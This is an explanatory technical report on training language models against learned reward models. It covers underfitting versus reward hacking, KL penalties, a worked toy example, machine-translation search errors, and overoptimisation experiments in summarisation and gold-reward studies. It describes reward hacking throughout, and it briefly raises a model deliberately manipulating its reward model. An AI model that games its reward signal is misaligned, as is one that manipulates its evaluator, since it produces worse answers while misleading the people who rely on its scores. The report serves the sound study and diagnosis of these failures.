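# Underfitting and reward hacking in language models trained on a reward model

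## How reward-model training works and the two ways it fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a summary is useful or a reply is tactful. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual procedure in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method widely known.

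The reward model's score is an estimate of what people want, and training a language model on it can fail in two opposite ways. The language model may learn too little from the score, which is called underfitting, or it may raise the score in ways that make its answers worse, which is called reward hacking. Users see a disappointing model in either case, but the obvious remedy for underfitting is more optimisation, while the obvious remedy for reward hacking is less.

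This section covers only learned reward models. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check the final answer or run the code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats training on these checks as a separate problem, because the score contains little noise and the hard part is finding the rare correct answers. Automatic checks can't measure helpfulness, tone or most aspects of safety, so developers still need reward models for those.

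### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they let the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a learner picks its actions. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). The model at the start of the last step is the reference policy, π_ref.

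A single comparison carries little information. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. One prompt asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious. The comparison records only the choice, so the reward model has to infer from thousands of such choices which features people cared about.

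The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_c beats y_r | x) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and r(x, y) the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust its parameters to minimise the average of this loss over all comparisons:

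loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training adjusts the parameters most in response to confident mistakes. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses.

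The comparisons also cover only the responses that annotators saw, so the reward model extrapolates when it scores a kind of response that was rare or absent in the data.

### From the score to a policy

In the last step the developers look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term, the mean score of the policy's own responses, is called the proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, meaning what the developers want. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. A policy that always gave a response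 with a reference probability of 0.02 would have a divergence of ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. The weight λ sets the penalty per nat. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference policy and raise its score by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

This objective has an exact solution, which Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives in a few lines. Take one prompt, and treat the probability of each response as a free variable, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Let η be the multiplier on that constraint. At the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

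r(y) − λ(1 + log(π(y) / π_ref(y))) + η = 0

Solving for π(y), and folding everything that is the same for all responses into one normalising constant, gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It therefore multiplies the odds between any two responses by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0.14, the odds in favour of the better-scoring response grow by 15% at λ = 1 and 106-fold at λ = 0.03. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ is large or small only relative to the spread of the scores.

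Real training only approximates this solution. Nobody can list all possible responses, so an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples some, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. Best-of-N is a simpler alternative that skips training. Developers draw N responses from an existing policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Flaws in the proxy reward affect this method too.

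### Underfitting, hacking and the terms around them

Policy underfitting means that the policy gains less true quality than the reward model could have supported. This can happen because the optimiser ran for too few steps or never sampled the good responses. It can also happen when the optimiser fully optimises its objective, if a large λ keeps the solution close to the reference policy. From here on, "underfitting" alone means policy underfitting.

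Liu and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation towards responses that have high predicted reward but not correspondingly high true utility. This would include a policy whose score rises while its quality stays flat. A narrower definition, in which the policy raises the proxy reward in ways that lower true quality, is more useful for telling the two failures apart. Overoptimisation is the stretch of training, or of weakening restraint on the policy, in which the mean proxy reward still rises but mean true quality falls. True quality is hard to observe, so researchers usually estimate it from human judgements or, in experiments, from a gold reward, which is the score of a stronger reward model kept out of training.

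The reward model can also fail in two ways. In reward-model underfitting, it predicts poorly even on the comparison pairs it trained on. In reward-model overfitting, it memorises particular pairs, so its accuracy keeps improving on those but gets worse on new ones. According to Lambert, the most common safeguard against overfitting is to go through the comparison data only once.

An underfitted reward model doesn't necessarily produce an underfitted policy. If the reward model has learned little more than that longer answers tend to be preferred, a policy can learn to maximize its score fully. The policy will then write long, padded answers, which is reward hacking.

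Overoptimisation also differs from overfitting. Lambert explains that overfitting appears as a gap in performance between two sets of data on the same task, whereas in overoptimisation the policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward only approximates the goal. Scoring new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal overoptimisation.

### Where the errors come from

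Lambert names three sources of error in the pipeline, and the web edition of his book credits them to John Schulman's invited talk at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Approximation error arises because the reward model cannot fit people's preferences. Estimation error comes from overfitting during reward-model training, and optimisation error comes from training the policy. Lambert's list is open-ended. He considers it an open research question which errors cause which of the failures users notice, but the definitions allow a partial answer.

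Approximation error and estimation error both put wrong scores on some responses, so both can contribute to reward hacking, though probably in different ways. A reward model that underfits will tend to have broad errors, such as giving too much credit for length or confidence across many prompts. One that overfits will tend to have scattered errors where it had few comparisons to learn from. Lambert's examples of overoptimisation include wordy, confident-sounding responses and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score. The wordy responses look more like a broad error and the repetition more like a scattered one, though this is a guess from the symptoms. Wrong scores can also lower quality without any hacking. If two responses of very different quality receive nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from them, but this is a limit of the reward model rather than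 policy underfitting.

Optimisation error contributes directly to policy underfitting. It can also hide reward hacking. If the reward model mistakenly gives its highest scores to bad responses, an optimiser that never finds those responses won't train the policy to produce them. A better optimiser would then make the policy worse. This is one reason a developer can't judge a reward model from one successful training run.

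None of the three errors covers a λ that is too large. Even with a good reward model and an exact optimiser, the policy will then gain too little, because the objective itself limits it. Theoretical work divides the errors differently. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) separates concentration error (the chance deviation of the best value on the training sample from its expected value), generalisation error and optimisation error. It defines optimisation error as the gap between the parameters that training reached and a stationary point of the training objective, and bounds that gap by the size of the gradient. This measure is usable, but a small gradient shows only that training has settled somewhere, possibly far from the best policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a separate error term for the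 mismatch that arises when training code estimates and clips the KL penalty instead of computing it exactly. It still doesn't count the choice of λ as an error, because its bound takes the penalised objective as the target.

### A worked example with three answers

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives a toy example in his paper. One prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality, measured as the probability that a user would find the answer acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model weights true quality at 60% and an irrelevant feature, which C has a lot of, at 40%. The resulting proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest, 0.02 above the best.

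This reward model looks good on the reference policy's own answers. Gans points out that its scores correlate positively with true quality there, and his numbers give a correlation of 0.88. If annotators compared pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy, the reward model would rank about 92% of the pairs correctly, because nearly all of them would compare A with B.

Gans reports mean true quality only at the start (0.743) and in the limit as λ approaches zero (0.4). The values at intermediate λ were calculated for this report by applying the exact solution π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/λ) to his numbers.

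| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.455 | 0.022 | 0.557 | 0.753 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.918 | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
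| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Limit, λ → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

As λ decreases down the table, the proxy reward keeps rising, but true quality peaks at about 0.862 near λ = 0.035 and then falls sharply. Below roughly λ = 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. Experiments with real language models have measured a similar rise and fall.

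At λ = 1 the policy underfits. Its true quality rises by 0.010, about 8% of the 0.119 gain possible with this reward model. This happens because λ is too large for scores that differ by at most 0.16. Optimisation error plays no part, since the calculation solves the objective exactly. At λ = 0.005 the policy hacks the reward, and two in three of its answers are C.

The derivatives with respect to 1/λ explain the turn. As 1/λ grows, mean proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy, which is never negative. Mean true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score under the same policy. This covariance is positive at first, because most of the variation is between A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the remaining variation is between A and C, which the reward model ranks wrongly,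 so the covariance becomes negative and true quality falls. The reward model stays fixed throughout, but its 92% accuracy applies only to the starting policy's answers, and the policy has since moved toward answers on which the scores are misleading.

If the proxy reward equalled true quality, underfitting would be the only remaining failure, because Gans proves that training would then improve the policy or leave it unchanged for every positive λ. In the toy case, raising the share of true quality in the score from 60% to 62% is enough to give A the highest score again, which raises the limit from 0.4 to 0.9. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under heavy optimisation, which depends on whether its very highest scores go to good answers.

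Best-of-N has the same problem without any training. When it samples from the reference policy, mean true quality peaks at 0.844 for N = 4. With N = 100, 87% of batches contain a C, and best-of-N always selects it when it is there, which lowers mean quality to 0.466.

The toy case is simpler than real training because it has three answers instead of an astronomical number, a perfect optimiser, and a known true quality for each answer. Even so, the two failures overlap. At λ = 0.1 the policy still gives the mediocre B 19% of the time, so it has room to improve, but it has already nearly doubled its use of C. Weakening the penalty further reduces B and increases C. Quality keeps rising for a while only because the gain from less B outweighs the loss from more C.

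This also makes the failures hard to diagnose. As λ decreases, mean true quality is 0.824 at λ = 0.1, rises to a peak, and falls back to 0.824 at about λ = 0.0135. A developer who measured only the finished model's quality could not tell these two policies apart, although the first needs a smaller λ and the second a larger one. The two policies do differ in proxy reward (0.594 and 0.623) and KL divergence (0.20 and 0.77 nats). But those figures help only if there is another run to compare them with, because a mean proxy reward of 0.623 by itself doesn't reveal which side of the peak the policy is on.

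## Machine translation: telling weak search from a bad score

Comparing two responses to the same prompt often shows whether a policy is underfitting or hacking the reward, even when average scores don't. The reward model scores a bad response from the policy and another response that people judge better. If the better response scores higher, the reward model ranked the pair correctly and the policy wasn't optimised well enough. Otherwise, the problem is in the reward model's scoring.

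Andrew Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineers, calls this the optimization verification test. His main example is a speech recogniser that hears "I love machine learning" and outputs "I love robots". The system can score any sentence against the audio, but there are far too many sentences to try, so a search algorithm looks for a high-scoring one. Call the correct sentence S* and the output S_out:

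- If Score(S*) > Score(S_out), the search missed a sentence that the score favoured, and the engineers should improve the search.
- If Score(S*) ≤ Score(S_out), the scoring function is wrong about this pair, and they should improve that instead.

Ng recommends running the test on every error in a development set and counting the results. If 95% of the errors come from the scoring function, even a perfect search algorithm would remove only about 5% of them. He also applies the test to reinforcement learning, using the example of a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands worse than a human pilot. The engineers compute the reward for both the pilot's flight and the algorithm's. The pilot's flight only has to be better than the algorithm's, even if a better one is possible.

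### What exact search found

Translation researchers call the two faults search errors and model errors. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as a higher probability for a worse translation. The score here is likelihood, the probability the model gives to a translation of the source sentence, and it involves no learned reward or human preference data. Translation is still a useful precedent because it also combines an imperfect score with an approximate optimiser, and researchers have managed to replace that optimiser with an exact one.

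A translation model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and finishes with an end marker. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the token probabilities. The standard search algorithm, beam search, extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps only the n most probable at each step, so it can discard the beginning of the most probable full translation.

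Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search method that is guaranteed to find the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. They ran beam search first and used the probability of its result as a floor. Then they searched depth-first and abandoned each partial translation once its probability fell below the floor. This never discards the most probable translation, because every token probability is below 1 and adding tokens can only lower the total. Whenever they found a more probable complete translation, they raised the floor to its probability. The method is too slow for a translation service but fast enough for research.

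They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable token each time) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
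| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one. Beam search never returned it, so about nine in ten of its search errors were missed empty translations. Increasing n to 100 reduced search errors only to 53.6%, and quality fell because the translations became too short.

An empty translation can score higher than a good one because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good translation has 25 tokens, counting the end marker, and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. An empty translation consists only of the end marker, so it ranks first if the model gives that marker a probability of 1 in 5,000 at the start. Longer translations multiply more factors, so their probabilities tend to be lower still.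 Consistent with this, Stahlberg and Byrne found that the best-scoring translation was empty for almost all source sentences above 40 tokens.

The problem affected several kinds of network. The rate of empty translations was 47.7% for a recurrent model, 41.2% for a convolutional one and 25.8% for a larger, highly tuned Transformer. Banning very short outputs didn't solve it, because exact search then favoured translations 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source. But when the researchers fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search reached 37.9 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, against 37.0 for beam search. Likelihood was a decent guide among translations of the right length, so most of the failure came from one broad error, a bias towards short outputs.

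This result exposes a gap in Ng's test. Suppose beam search returns a clumsy translation and the model gives the human translation a higher probability. The test correctly finds a search error, but a better search would return whatever scores highest, which may be an empty translation rather than the human one. Before adopting a stronger optimiser, a developer should therefore also look at the highest-scoring responses it finds.

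### Whether the translation model was wrong

Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on choosing the translation with the highest likelihood. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from their own models. Depending on the language pair, 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had only about 1.2 on average. The ordinary samples were reasonable. When the best of fewer than 30 samples was picked using the human translation, it matched or beat beam search in most cases.

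*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can give its highest probability to a terrible output. For example, a scientific paper might have 2^100 equally good abstracts, while one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad outputs. Each good abstract is so improbable that every bad output outranks it, although sampling would produce a bad one only once in a trillion draws. The study's exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model, found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts. Two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions still had rates of 16% and 7.7%.

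I find this defence of likelihood convincing, but it doesn't apply to reward models. Likelihood estimates how often a text occurs, so a rare good answer can correctly be given a lower likelihood than a common bad one, whereas a reward model is wrong if it scores the worse response higher. The argument about maximising does apply to reward models, because a policy trained with a very small λ approaches exact search on the reward.

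### The test on a reward model

In the three-answer example, A is the best answer and has a proxy reward of 0.62. If the policy outputs B, which scores 0.48, the test shows that optimisation fell short. If it outputs C, which scores 0.64, the test shows a fault in the score. Both diagnoses are correct, even though the prompt and the reward model are the same.

Counting the B and C answers distinguishes the two policies, which average quality could not do. At λ = 0.1, 83% of the answers other than A are B, which suggests lowering λ. At λ = 0.0135, nearly all of them are C, which suggests raising it. The counts can indicate which way to change λ but not its best value, since B and C are equally common at λ = 0.05, while quality peaks near 0.035.

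To establish reward hacking, a developer has to find a fault in the score and also check that training made the overrated kind of response more common. At λ = 1 the policy gives C 2.2% of the time, up from 2.0% before training, so it has barely exploited the error.

### Doubts about the verdict

The KL penalty complicates the finding that optimisation fell short. Ng's search algorithms are supposed to find the highest score, whereas a penalised policy is supposed to give up some reward to stay near the reference policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the cost as a smaller space for the policy to explore. A better response with a higher score may therefore be rare because the objective makes it so. To check, the developer can compare the two responses on the penalised objective, using

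r(x, y) − λ·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

If this quantity is larger for the better response, moving probability from the worse response to the better one would raise the objective, so the optimiser has not reached the optimum. At the exact optimum, the quantity is the same for every response. In the toy example at λ = 1, it is 0.554 for both A and B, which correctly identifies λ, rather than the optimiser, as the cause of the failure. The penalty can outweigh a higher score when the better response is unlikely under the reference model. If the better response scores 1 point higher but its reference log-probability is 20 nats lower, then at λ = 0.1 the optimal policy produces it about once for every 22,000 times it produces the worse one.

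Real models may fall well short of the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how often an exactly optimised model would assign the higher probability to the preferred response in a pair. For four open chat models, the median figure over a range of penalty weights was between 73% and 98%, after adjusting for length. The actual figures were 53% or 54%. But the calculation assumes perfect training on accurate preferences for those same pairs, so some of the gap probably reflects different training data rather than weak optimisation.

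Another possibility is that the policy never sampled the better response, so it had no chance to learn from its score. Best-of-N sampling from the reference policy can help test this. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) points out that best-of-N separates the quality of the reward model from the optimisation process of PPO. If best-of-N gives responses with higher proxy reward than the trained policy's, and people also prefer them, the reference policy could already produce good responses and training failed to exploit them. If the proxy reward is higher but people like the responses less, the score is wrong. If even a large N produces nothing as good as the response that prompted the test, the reference policy rarely or never gives such responses, and more steps of the same training are unlikely to find them.

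Training can produce a better policy than best-of-N, although *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tests training methods on small arithmetic puzzles, suggests treating best-of-N accuracy as an intuitive upper bound. In the toy example, best-of-N peaks at a true quality of 0.844, while the penalised policy reaches 0.862. A policy that beats best-of-N may therefore still be underfitting. A reward model that works well with best-of-N may also fail under heavier training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy generally tracked the results of best-of-N more closely than those of PPO. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, similarly concluded that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO training.

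The source of the better response matters too. Developers often take it from a human writer or a stronger model, and the reward model may score such text unreliably. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward scores with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. The two broadly agreed, but the reward models overrated certain models, including a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that sometimes outscored much stronger ones. The test will overcount failures of optimisation if the better response comes from an overrated model, and undercount them if it comes from an underrated model or human writer.

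The safest source is the reference policy. People can pick the best of, say, 16 of its samples without seeing the scores. Using its samples also guarantees that the policy could have produced the response. If people suspect a particular flaw, they can edit only that flaw in a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this by adding padding, jargon or other suspect features to a base response, and found that the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Some doubt remains because the trained policy's own response may also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how reward models become inaccurate as training changes the policy's responses. But if this makes the score too high, the test has still found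 a real fault.

Finally, a single prompt is weak evidence. If 12 of 20 errors point to weak optimisation, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 36% to 81%. With 180 of 300, it narrows to 54% to 66%. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts for a related purpose. The developer should compare scores within each prompt and then count the results, because scores from different prompts have no common zero.

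The count also needs to be compared with the reward model's usual error rate. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models often reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons, no doubt partly because annotators disagree. A reward model that ranks the better response lower on 30% of the policy's errors may therefore be doing no worse than usual. A share of 70% would be much stronger evidence that training has moved the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

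## Summarisation and gold-reward experiments: quality rises, then falls

Inspecting a policy's errors can show whether underfitting or reward hacking dominates at one point in training. Seeing the first turn into the second requires a series of policies trained against the same reward model with different amounts of optimisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a series for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and had people judge the resulting summaries.

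### Summaries judged by people

The policies had to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Each post came with a short summary by its writer. The researchers trained a language model to imitate these summaries and used it as the reference policy. They then fitted a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to human comparisons and ran PPO against it several times, each time with a different KL penalty weight λ. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

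Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined, even though the mean proxy reward kept rising. At the highest level of optimisation, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

Halving λ from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. At λ = 0.07 it was 9.4 nats. Stiennon and colleagues also printed summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy was 250 nats. Over 48 tokens that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as probable under this policy as under the reference policy. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing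 logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Most of the other summaries also had someone "stubbornly" doing something, and many ended with a misspelt plea for help. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

The reward model had little chance to learn that such text is bad. Its training comparisons used summaries from human writers, supervised models and lightly optimised policies that had moved no more than about 3.2 nats from their starting points. For the next reward model, the researchers added about 12,000 comparisons involving the policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this new reward model moved 18.0 nats, and labellers preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. How far a policy can safely move therefore depends on the reward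 model.

The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model of the same size, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the trained policy. Agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. The trained policy's summaries were probably closer to each other in quality and harder for anyone to rank, which makes the reward model's lower accuracy weaker evidence of hacking.

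Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N, with N up to 2,048. Its KL divergence needs no measurement. Let u be a response's percentile when the reference policy's responses are ranked by proxy reward. A single draw has density 1 at every u, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives, if there are no ties,

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

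The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference policy is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512. At the same mean proxy reward, labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policies had moved further from the reference policy.

### A model in place of the judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost of collecting the many judgements needed to fit a curve. Their gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for testing. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the remaining pairs and served as proxies. The researchers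 then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold reward.

It rose and then fell, as human preference had in the summarisation experiment. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in mean gold reward over the initial policy. The coefficients α and β differ for each method and proxy, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight λ. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and found that it predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, because its slope at that starting point is infinite.

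A short calculation shows why the square root of KL is a natural scale. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/λ), as the exact solution does, raises the mean reward by s²/λ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence is then s²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives a proxy gain of s√(2·KL), which is linear in d. The same calculation predicts that halving λ should quadruple the KL divergence, which is close to the fivefold increase in the summarisation runs.

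### Where the peaks are

For best-of-N, the slope of the gold curve is

dR/dd = α − 2βd

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the score is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but by the formula this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the gain is 0.45 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 0.6 at a divergence of 4, and falls back to 0.45 at 9. At 16, the policy is no better than the one it started from.

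For reinforcement learning the slope is

dR/dd = α − β − β log d

which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of β·exp(α/β − 1), at a KL divergence of exp(2α/β − 2). With α = 0.6 and an invented β of 0.3, the gain peaks at 0.82 at a KL divergence of 7.4. Reducing β to 0.2 moves the peak out to 55 nats and raises it to 1.48. The ratio α/β sits in an exponent, so a modest improvement in the proxy can allow much more training.

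The two curves also fall at different rates. Best-of-N loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, while reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times (e²).

### Why the gold reward turns down

Gao and colleagues explain this rise and fall in quality with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. They draw on a published classification of the ways this can happen, two of which matter most here.

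The first is noise, where the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for errors that happen to be positive. If the error and the gold reward are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward. Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller but never negative, so it can't explain the fall in gold reward.

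Gold reward falls only if the relation between proxy and gold changes as the policy moves, as it did in the three-answer example. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and a policy can then produce answers much longer than any in the data. The researchers attribute most of β to failures of this type and interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy curve as the effect of noise.

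Results for individual prompts vary a lot around the averages. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy reward, but its gold reward was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole that lets water through, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

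Gold reward is therefore also an imperfect measure of quality. The proxies were built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model and may share some of its errors. If both overrate the same kind of answer, a policy can exploit the error without any fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between the gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of their setup. The labellers' judgements in the summarisation experiment are better evidence that quality falls at all, though the gold-reward experiments better show the shape of the fall.

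### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the fall in gold reward. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes of proxy reward model, while β shrank smoothly as size increased, so the peak was higher and came further from the initial policy.

More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons didn't make up for a lack of data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693, and four passes over them gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, and only this third run improved the gold reward noticeably.

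Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow their curves.

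Surprisingly, the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the KL penalty used to restrain it. A larger penalty coefficient λ made the KL divergence level off sooner, so it acted much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. This suggests that a well-chosen λ can keep a policy near the peak gold reward but can't raise that peak. The researchers caution that the finding may be sensitive to their training settings, and later experiments have revisited it.

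KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. In best-of-N it grows only with the logarithm of N, while in unpenalised reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed far more KL divergence, both to improve and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two rewards at first but reached a higher peak gold reward.

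A developer can also replace the reward model partway through, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues work out the effect of splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model each time:

k · (d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. Because α doesn't change, new rounds would not reduce noise.

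The quality of a reward model is hard to measure on a fixed test set, even though the results above suggest that a better reward model produces a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges that read two stories and write a verdict. The gold standard was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. The results are Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score, as in chess. One policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was at 542, although the off-the-shelf judge was far less accurate on the test stories (60.0%, compared with 83.2% for the first judge).

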